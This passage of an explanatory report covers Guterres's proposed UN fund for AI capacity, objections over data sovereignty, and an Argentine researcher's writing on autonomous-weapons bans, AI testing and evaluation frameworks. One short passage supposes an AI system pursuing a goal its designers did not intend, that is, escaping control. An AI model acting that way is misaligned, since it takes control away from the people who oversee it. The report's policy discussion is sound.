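The platform donation would need very wide participation to raise $1 billion, since it would have to cover transactions worth $2 trillion at the higher rate or $10 trillion at the lower one. Guterres cited the airline ticket levy that has raised more than $2.5 billion for Unitaid, a global health agency, since 2006. But governments impose that levy on passengers, while platforms could refuse to take part. The $83,155 that companies gave the Joint SDG Fund is a less encouraging precedent. Bonds have a better record and almost doubled Gavi's funding in their first five years. However, they only bring forward money that governments are already bound to pay.

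Spread over two to four years, the target of $1 billion to $3 billion comes to between $250 million and $1.5 billion a year, which is closer to the Advisory Body's target than it looks. Guterres made a bigger change to who would benefit, reserving the fund mainly for countries at levels 0 and 1. He expected these to be mostly the least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states. Argentina belongs to none of these groups, so the university in the illustration would probably get no grant. It might still receive donated computing time, because Guterres moved gifts in kind into a separate matching service open to countries at every level.

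The Advisory Body had wanted civil society on the fund's board. Guterres instead proposed a steering committee of donors, UN bodies and others, such as representatives of recipients, and put civil society in an advisory group with the smaller donors. Independent technical experts would assess proposals, and the fund would close once it had met its goals.

A third element was a platform where funders would coordinate their plans. The need for one had grown since the final report. Governments and companies had announced large sums for AI, including a $60 billion fund for Africa, often without saying where the money would come from. Guterres counted 48 vulnerable countries outside Africa that these announcements might not cover.

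### Where the fund stood in late 2026

In February 2026, Guterres settled on the top of his range, calling for $3 billion at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). In the speech, which the United Nations published, he said that this was less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue, but he did not name a company willing to pay it.

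Five months later he told a conference in Shanghai that he would soon present recommendations for the fund, as Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reported. The network had moved faster. More than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for what the UN now calls the Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building. Nominating an existing centre costs much less than paying into a fund.

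The next opportunity was a summit on AI safety that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown on 23 November. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reported that the organisers expected pledges. Guterres said at the summit that countries' ability to manage AI risks "remains deeply unequal". AllAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), which carries the UN's news report, describes the fund only as something he "has proposed". Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that the summit ended with a call for governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, and that participants suggested shared regional pools of GPUs. Neither the AllAfrica nor the Xinhua report mentions a pledge to the fund. Guterres leaves office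 at the end of December, so the fund will also need a new advocate.

The case for paying had become stronger by the time of the Bridgetown summit. In 2024 the Advisory Body had argued mostly from fairness and development, though its design included safety testing. By the summit, the emphasis had shifted to whether countries could check AI systems built elsewhere and respond when something went wrong. Gill, the UN's technology envoy, cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. The scientific panel had just published a brief on the value of testing AI in a country's own languages, since models can be less safe in many of them. Rich countries have a direct interest in this work because, as Gill pointed out, the risks cross borders.

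### Objections over data and sovereignty

Itziar Castelló, who studies corporate responsibility at Bayes Business School in London, criticised the proposal in the week the final report appeared. Hamish Armstrong reported for the school's university that she wanted the UN and Western countries to go beyond a fund and prevent the abuse of data. She argued that AI platforms are part of the public sphere where citizens deliberate, and that authorities should treat them as democratic institutions, not merely as private technology. She called for a global framework, followed by regulation and codes of conduct for companies.

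The best reply is that the Advisory Body never meant the fund to do this alone. It also recommended a global data framework, with common standards for the origin and use of training data, and data trusts, which would hold and share data under agreed terms. But the members stated that the framework would create no new data rights. It would also do little about the influence of AI platforms on public debate, Castelló's main concern. Guterres's 2025 plan suggested that companies could offer cheap services in return for access to emerging markets and talent, which made the issue more pressing. The fund could reduce the danger by attaching data protection conditions to every grant and gift.

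Shortly before the first policy dialogue, Globethics' Latin American and Caribbean position paper, *A Fair, Sovereign and Inclusive AI Governance* (2026), called for international cooperation to aim at technological sovereignty, a region's capacity to develop and govern AI without depending on foreign infrastructure and models. Thirty civil society and academic organisations contributed to it. According to the paper, Latin America and the Caribbean receive only 1.12% of global AI investment, while people there label data and moderate content for the industry, often in precarious conditions.

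They asked for regional computing centres, independent capacity to audit AI systems, programmes to train specialists and bring emigrants back, and a common UNESCO method for identifying each country's gaps. They also proposed a regional innovation fund and a separate fund for data in indigenous and creole languages. Local institutions and communities would manage the language fund, and the developers of the most advanced models would have to help pay for it. Anyone using indigenous cultural data would need the community's free, prior and informed consent, so the cloud company in the illustration could not take the Quechua recordings without it.

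Much of this is compatible with the capacity fund. The Advisory Body also wanted shared computing and regional centres, and described the network as a catalyst for local capabilities, "not as a concentrator of hardware, talent and data". The disagreement is over how much dependence to accept at the start. For the poorest countries, Guterres recommended a small local facility supplemented by cloud services, because it needs less money up front. That is sensible for a country with unreliable electricity, but it leaves the country reliant on foreign suppliers. A regional centre would give its members more control, although it would still have to buy chips from the same few manufacturers.

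Independent auditing is the most useful of the paper's demands in the short run, since a country can learn to test a foreign model long before it can build a rival. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said in Bridgetown that a government buying access to an AI model should also be able to cut it off in an emergency, and that this should be a condition of the sale.

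## What Martínez has said and written in public

Martínez's fullest known statements on AI policy date from before October 2023, so they show the views she brought to the Advisory Body, not her opinion of its proposals. She had asked for a UN agency for AI and for rigorous testing before certain AI systems go on sale, both of which go further than the final report's recommendations.

### A treaty against autonomous weapons

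Martínez and Ricardo Rodríguez, her colleague in the computing department at the University of Buenos Aires, wrote *La I.A., la nueva carrera armamentista y el rol de los científicos* ("AI, the new arms race and the role of scientists"). The article calls for a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. It credits two organisers, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and SEHLAC, a Latin American network concerned with armed violence. It is undated, but it discusses the AI principles that Google published in June 2018, so they must have finished it after that.

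They wanted the ban in place before anyone could build autonomous weapons, which they expected to happen within decades. They pointed to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five countries keep nuclear weapons simply because they had tested them before the treaty existed. An early ban would create no such privileged group.

They also opposed waiting for a precise definition of autonomy, warning that insisting on one leads to inaction. The word can mean that a machine looks after itself or that nobody outside controls it. Engineers could also add autonomy to almost any conventional weapon. Their working definition excludes guided missiles and remotely piloted drones, because humans make all the decisions to attack. That definition is enough to start negotiations, but a treaty would still have to settle the borderline cases.

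The article raises several legal problems. A programmer would have to teach the weapon to tell a civilian from a combatant, and to judge whether the harm to civilians was proportionate to the military aim. If the weapon made a mistake, it would be unclear whether the commander, the operator or the programmer should be held responsible.

Under their treaty, states would not develop lethal autonomous weapons and would use AI only for peaceful purposes. An International Artificial Intelligence Agency within the UN would enforce it. The Advisory Body later agreed that machines which autonomously target people cross a red line, but it decided against recommending an agency for the time being. Martínez and Rodríguez wanted an agency to enforce a weapons treaty, whereas the Advisory Body was considering AI in general, so the two positions are not direct opposites. Still, the requirement to use AI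 only for peaceful purposes is so broad that, read literally, it would forbid an army to use AI to translate documents.

Martínez returned to the subject in February 2020, when the campaign, an alliance of 82 organisations, held a global meeting in Buenos Aires. Notife's *Buenos Aires* (2020) reports her comments to the news agency Télam. She said that autonomous weapons did not exist yet but that people could already build them with available tools. She added that the work would not need large investments, because AI is software and so much code is free. The danger she saw was that people could hack the software and that programming errors would cause disaster once they reached a weapon, not that machines would become conscious, which she said would never happen.

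Her point about cheap code weakens the case for the agency she had proposed. The Advisory Body later rejected nuclear-style inspections, partly because such weapons would be easy to hide. A treaty could still work without inspectors if it made governments unwilling to buy or deploy such weapons. María Pía Devoto, who hosted the meeting, cited the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons as a precedent.

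Her dismissal of conscious machines is less convincing as an answer to fears about losing control of AI, because a system can pursue a goal its designers did not intend without being conscious. The Advisory Body took loss of control more seriously and did not rule it out.

### The duties of scientists

Martínez and Rodríguez thought AI researchers had a particular duty to warn the public, to avoid repeating the mistake made with atomic energy. They cited an open letter against autonomous weapons that thousands of researchers backed at a 2015 conference in Buenos Aires, and another in 2017 from the heads of 116 companies. They also praised the more than 3,000 Google employees who had asked the company to abandon Project Maven, a Pentagon contract.

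According to the article, scientists should both give warnings and explain what AI can and cannot do, so that political debate avoids complacency and fatalism. The article does not meet this standard when it calls Maven a project for "killer drones", since Google's software analysed drone footage. It also recommends that researchers find ways to build ethical constraints into AI systems from the start, and that universities teach ethics to future AI developers.

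The article ends with the use of opaque algorithms in everyday decisions, which some scientists considered a more urgent problem than killer robots. Martínez and Rodríguez described a 1991 study of 987 dead people which found that left-handers had died nine years earlier than right-handers. The sample was misleading because, in older generations, many left-handed children had been forced to use their right hands. The people who counted as left-handed were therefore younger on average, and those who had already died had died young. An insurer that fed the result into an algorithm would have overcharged left-handed customers.

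They doubted that companies could solve the problem by publishing their code or training data, because many of these systems are too complex to examine in detail. They preferred research into systems that can justify their decisions. Such research is close to Martínez's field, where a program can often list the rules and facts behind a conclusion.

### Translators, neutrality and testing

Martínez gave her broadest account of AI and politics in a series of interviews that became a chapter of *Inteligencia artificial y política* (2022), which grew out of a seminar. She began with the difficulty scientists and politicians have in understanding each other. A concept that a computer scientist has defined formally may mean nothing to a political scientist, or something quite different. She wanted translators who knew the technical basics and had worked in politics, rather than programmers trained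 in politics or politicians trained in AI. She thought the gap was so wide that it needed more than one layer of translators. Her model was the UN's disarmament research institute, whose experts explain political concerns to scientists and technical problems to diplomats.

This is a good argument for something like the scientific panel, although she made it about two years before the Advisory Body recommended one in its final report. It also points to a weakness in the panel governments created. Its forty experts can assess the research, but support staff will have to do much of the translating, and governments provided no new regular funding for them.

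Martínez was wary of international help with AI policy. She said bodies such as the OECD and the Inter-American Development Bank had useful experience but also tried to impose an agenda, and often influenced which industries a country chose for AI. She called this the old problem of funding and autonomy, and said Argentina should ask which fields suited it. The same problem applies to the capacity fund, because Guterres's plan gives donors seats on the steering committee.

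Martínez also criticized Argentina. The country's agency for access to public information had spent six months consulting universities, companies and civil groups on a new data protection bill. She approved of the bill's reliance on general principles, which could outlast changes in technology. But officials who wanted to work with data did not know which laws applied to them, and the country had no comprehensive plan for digital literacy. The training for public officials that the Advisory Body later proposed would be more useful here than free computing time, which would not solve the problem.

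Martínez spends much of the chapter disputing the belief that AI is neutral and that only its use can be good or bad. Designers make choices that reflect their own lives, and she thought the average designer was probably a white man of 35 to 40 in the northern hemisphere. A digital assistant built by such a person is designed for users who behave as he imagined, and language is likely to be the first thing to go wrong. The data are also a problem, because statistical conclusions about a population require a representative sample, and data from the web leave out everyone who is not online. They also record what people decided but not why.

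Another limit Martínez saw in systems that learn from data is that "they do not know that they do not know", whereas a responsible person who is unsure stops. She gave the example of a self-driving car that fails to brake because a child has put a sticker of a toaster on a stop sign. Researchers have fooled image recognition software with stickers, but they generally used carefully computed patterns, so an ordinary sticker would be much less likely to work. She proposed combining learning from data with the explicit rules and common-sense knowledge that her own branch of AI studies.

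The chapter predates ChatGPT, and one of its judgements looks worse now. Martínez wanted to keep artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, out of political debate because she thought nobody was building it or would do so soon. OpenAI and DeepMind had already said it was their goal. Her more practical warning, that AI does not need to be very intelligent to do harm, is more convincing. She cited autonomous weapons, which she now said existed. If she was right, it was too late to ban them before anyone built one, though governments have banned existing weapons before, such as landmines.

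Her main proposal was to treat some AI systems like medicines, which cannot go straight from the laboratory to the patient. She argued that systems that automate processes humans ought to control should be rigorously tested and inspected before they reach the market, and that only the state could organise this. None of the Advisory Body's seven recommendations would require such testing.

The comparison with medicines has limits. An approved drug stays the same, whereas companies keep updating their software, and a general-purpose model has no single use for an inspector to test. Martínez herself raised the related difficulty that people stop calling a technology AI once they are used to it, as happened with robot vacuum cleaners, so a law can easily cover too much or too little. Her criterion partly avoids this because it depends on the task, not the technique, though society would still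 have to decide which tasks need human control.

### Panels and military advice since 2023

On 9 December 2024, less than three months after the final report, Martínez spoke on an online panel in Spanish about AI and the rule of law in Latin America and the Caribbean. Inter-American Dialogue's notice, *The Challenges of Artificial Intelligence (AI) to the Rule of Law* (2024), lists the philanthropic organisation Luminate as co-organiser. The starting point was Luminate's forthcoming survey of public opinion in Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Mexico. The panel was to discuss algorithmic bias in policing and the courts, the UN's role in governing AI, and how far voices from the Global South are heard.

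The next July she joined a debate in Zaragoza, at a summer school run by the Spanish research council's AI network and the education programme EduCaixa. The moderator, Albert Sabater, asked how to protect rights without treating regulation and innovation as opposites, and how to keep international cooperation from becoming a race to the bottom while the United States favoured flexibility. Pompeu Casanovas, who works at the same institute as Martínez, later wrote up his own answers in *Sobre la falsa elección entre la regulación y la innovación* (2025). He thought that the European Union's response to American tariffs had exposed its weakness and left it in no position to lecture others. In her 2022 chapter, Martínez had called Europe the most advanced international actor on AI regulation, mainly because it was willing to debate the subject in public.

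She also served as an expert adviser to the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, according to her Inter-American Dialogue biography. The Dutch government started the commission in 2023. Her profile on the website of HCSS, a research centre in The Hague, links her to the guidance report *Responsible by Design*, published in September 2025. Neither her biographies nor the accounts of the two panels record what she argued, so the commission's conclusions cannot be attributed to her.

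The commission's name sets it apart from her article with Rodríguez, since "responsible" military AI implies that armies will use AI. Martínez could advise on that use and still want a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Advising on it would be harder to reconcile with support for a treaty that allowed only peaceful uses of AI, unless she saw responsible use as second best. The commission also covers military uses, which the scientific panel and the policy dialogue leave out.

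### A framework for judging AI tests

Officials who follow Martínez's call for testing need a way to judge the results. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) is a guide for policymakers, researchers and companies. Martínez is the ninth of its ten authors, most of whom work in Argentina. They warn that without good evaluations, governments may rely on incomplete, misleading or selectively reported information.

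The paper's framework divides an evaluation into seven elements. To take an example that is not from the paper, suppose a ministry wants to buy a chatbot that answers questions about pensions, and the supplier reports that the chatbot got 90 out of 100 test questions right.

| Element | What the official would ask | What might emerge |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Which ability did the test measure, and why? | Knowledge of pension rules, to help decide on a purchase |
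| Task | What kind of answer did the system have to give? | It chose from four options, but citizens will ask open questions |
| Evaluated subject | Which version did the supplier test, with which settings and tools? | An older version with access to a legal database |
| Inputs | Where did the questions come from? | A public exam that the model may have seen in training |
| Evaluation instance | Who judged the answers, and by what criteria? | An answer key, so nobody judged whether the advice was clear |
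| Measurement | Which score did the supplier use, and what did it compare it with? | Accuracy, with no comparison with human staff |
| Analysis | How certain is the score, and where did the system fail? | A margin of about six points either way; most errors concern widows' pensions |

The 90% score now looks much less informative. When an AI model does the judging, the framework also says it should not be the model under test or one from the same family, because models tend to favour their own output.

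Carro and colleagues describe existing practice and do not set a pass mark, so the ministry would still have to decide how many errors it could accept. They tried the framework on only three papers and suggest it could become the basis for a searchable collection of evaluations. The framework could also help the safety institutes that the Advisory Body wanted to link, since institutes in different countries need common terms to compare their results. But it cannot make a company disclose which version it tested or what the training data contained.

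The paper also leaves out studies of what happens once people use a system. This keeps the framework manageable but omits much of what concerned Martínez in 2022, when she insisted that AI systems do not exist in a vacuum. The pension chatbot could pass a well-designed test and still leave older people worse off if the ministry closed its telephone line.
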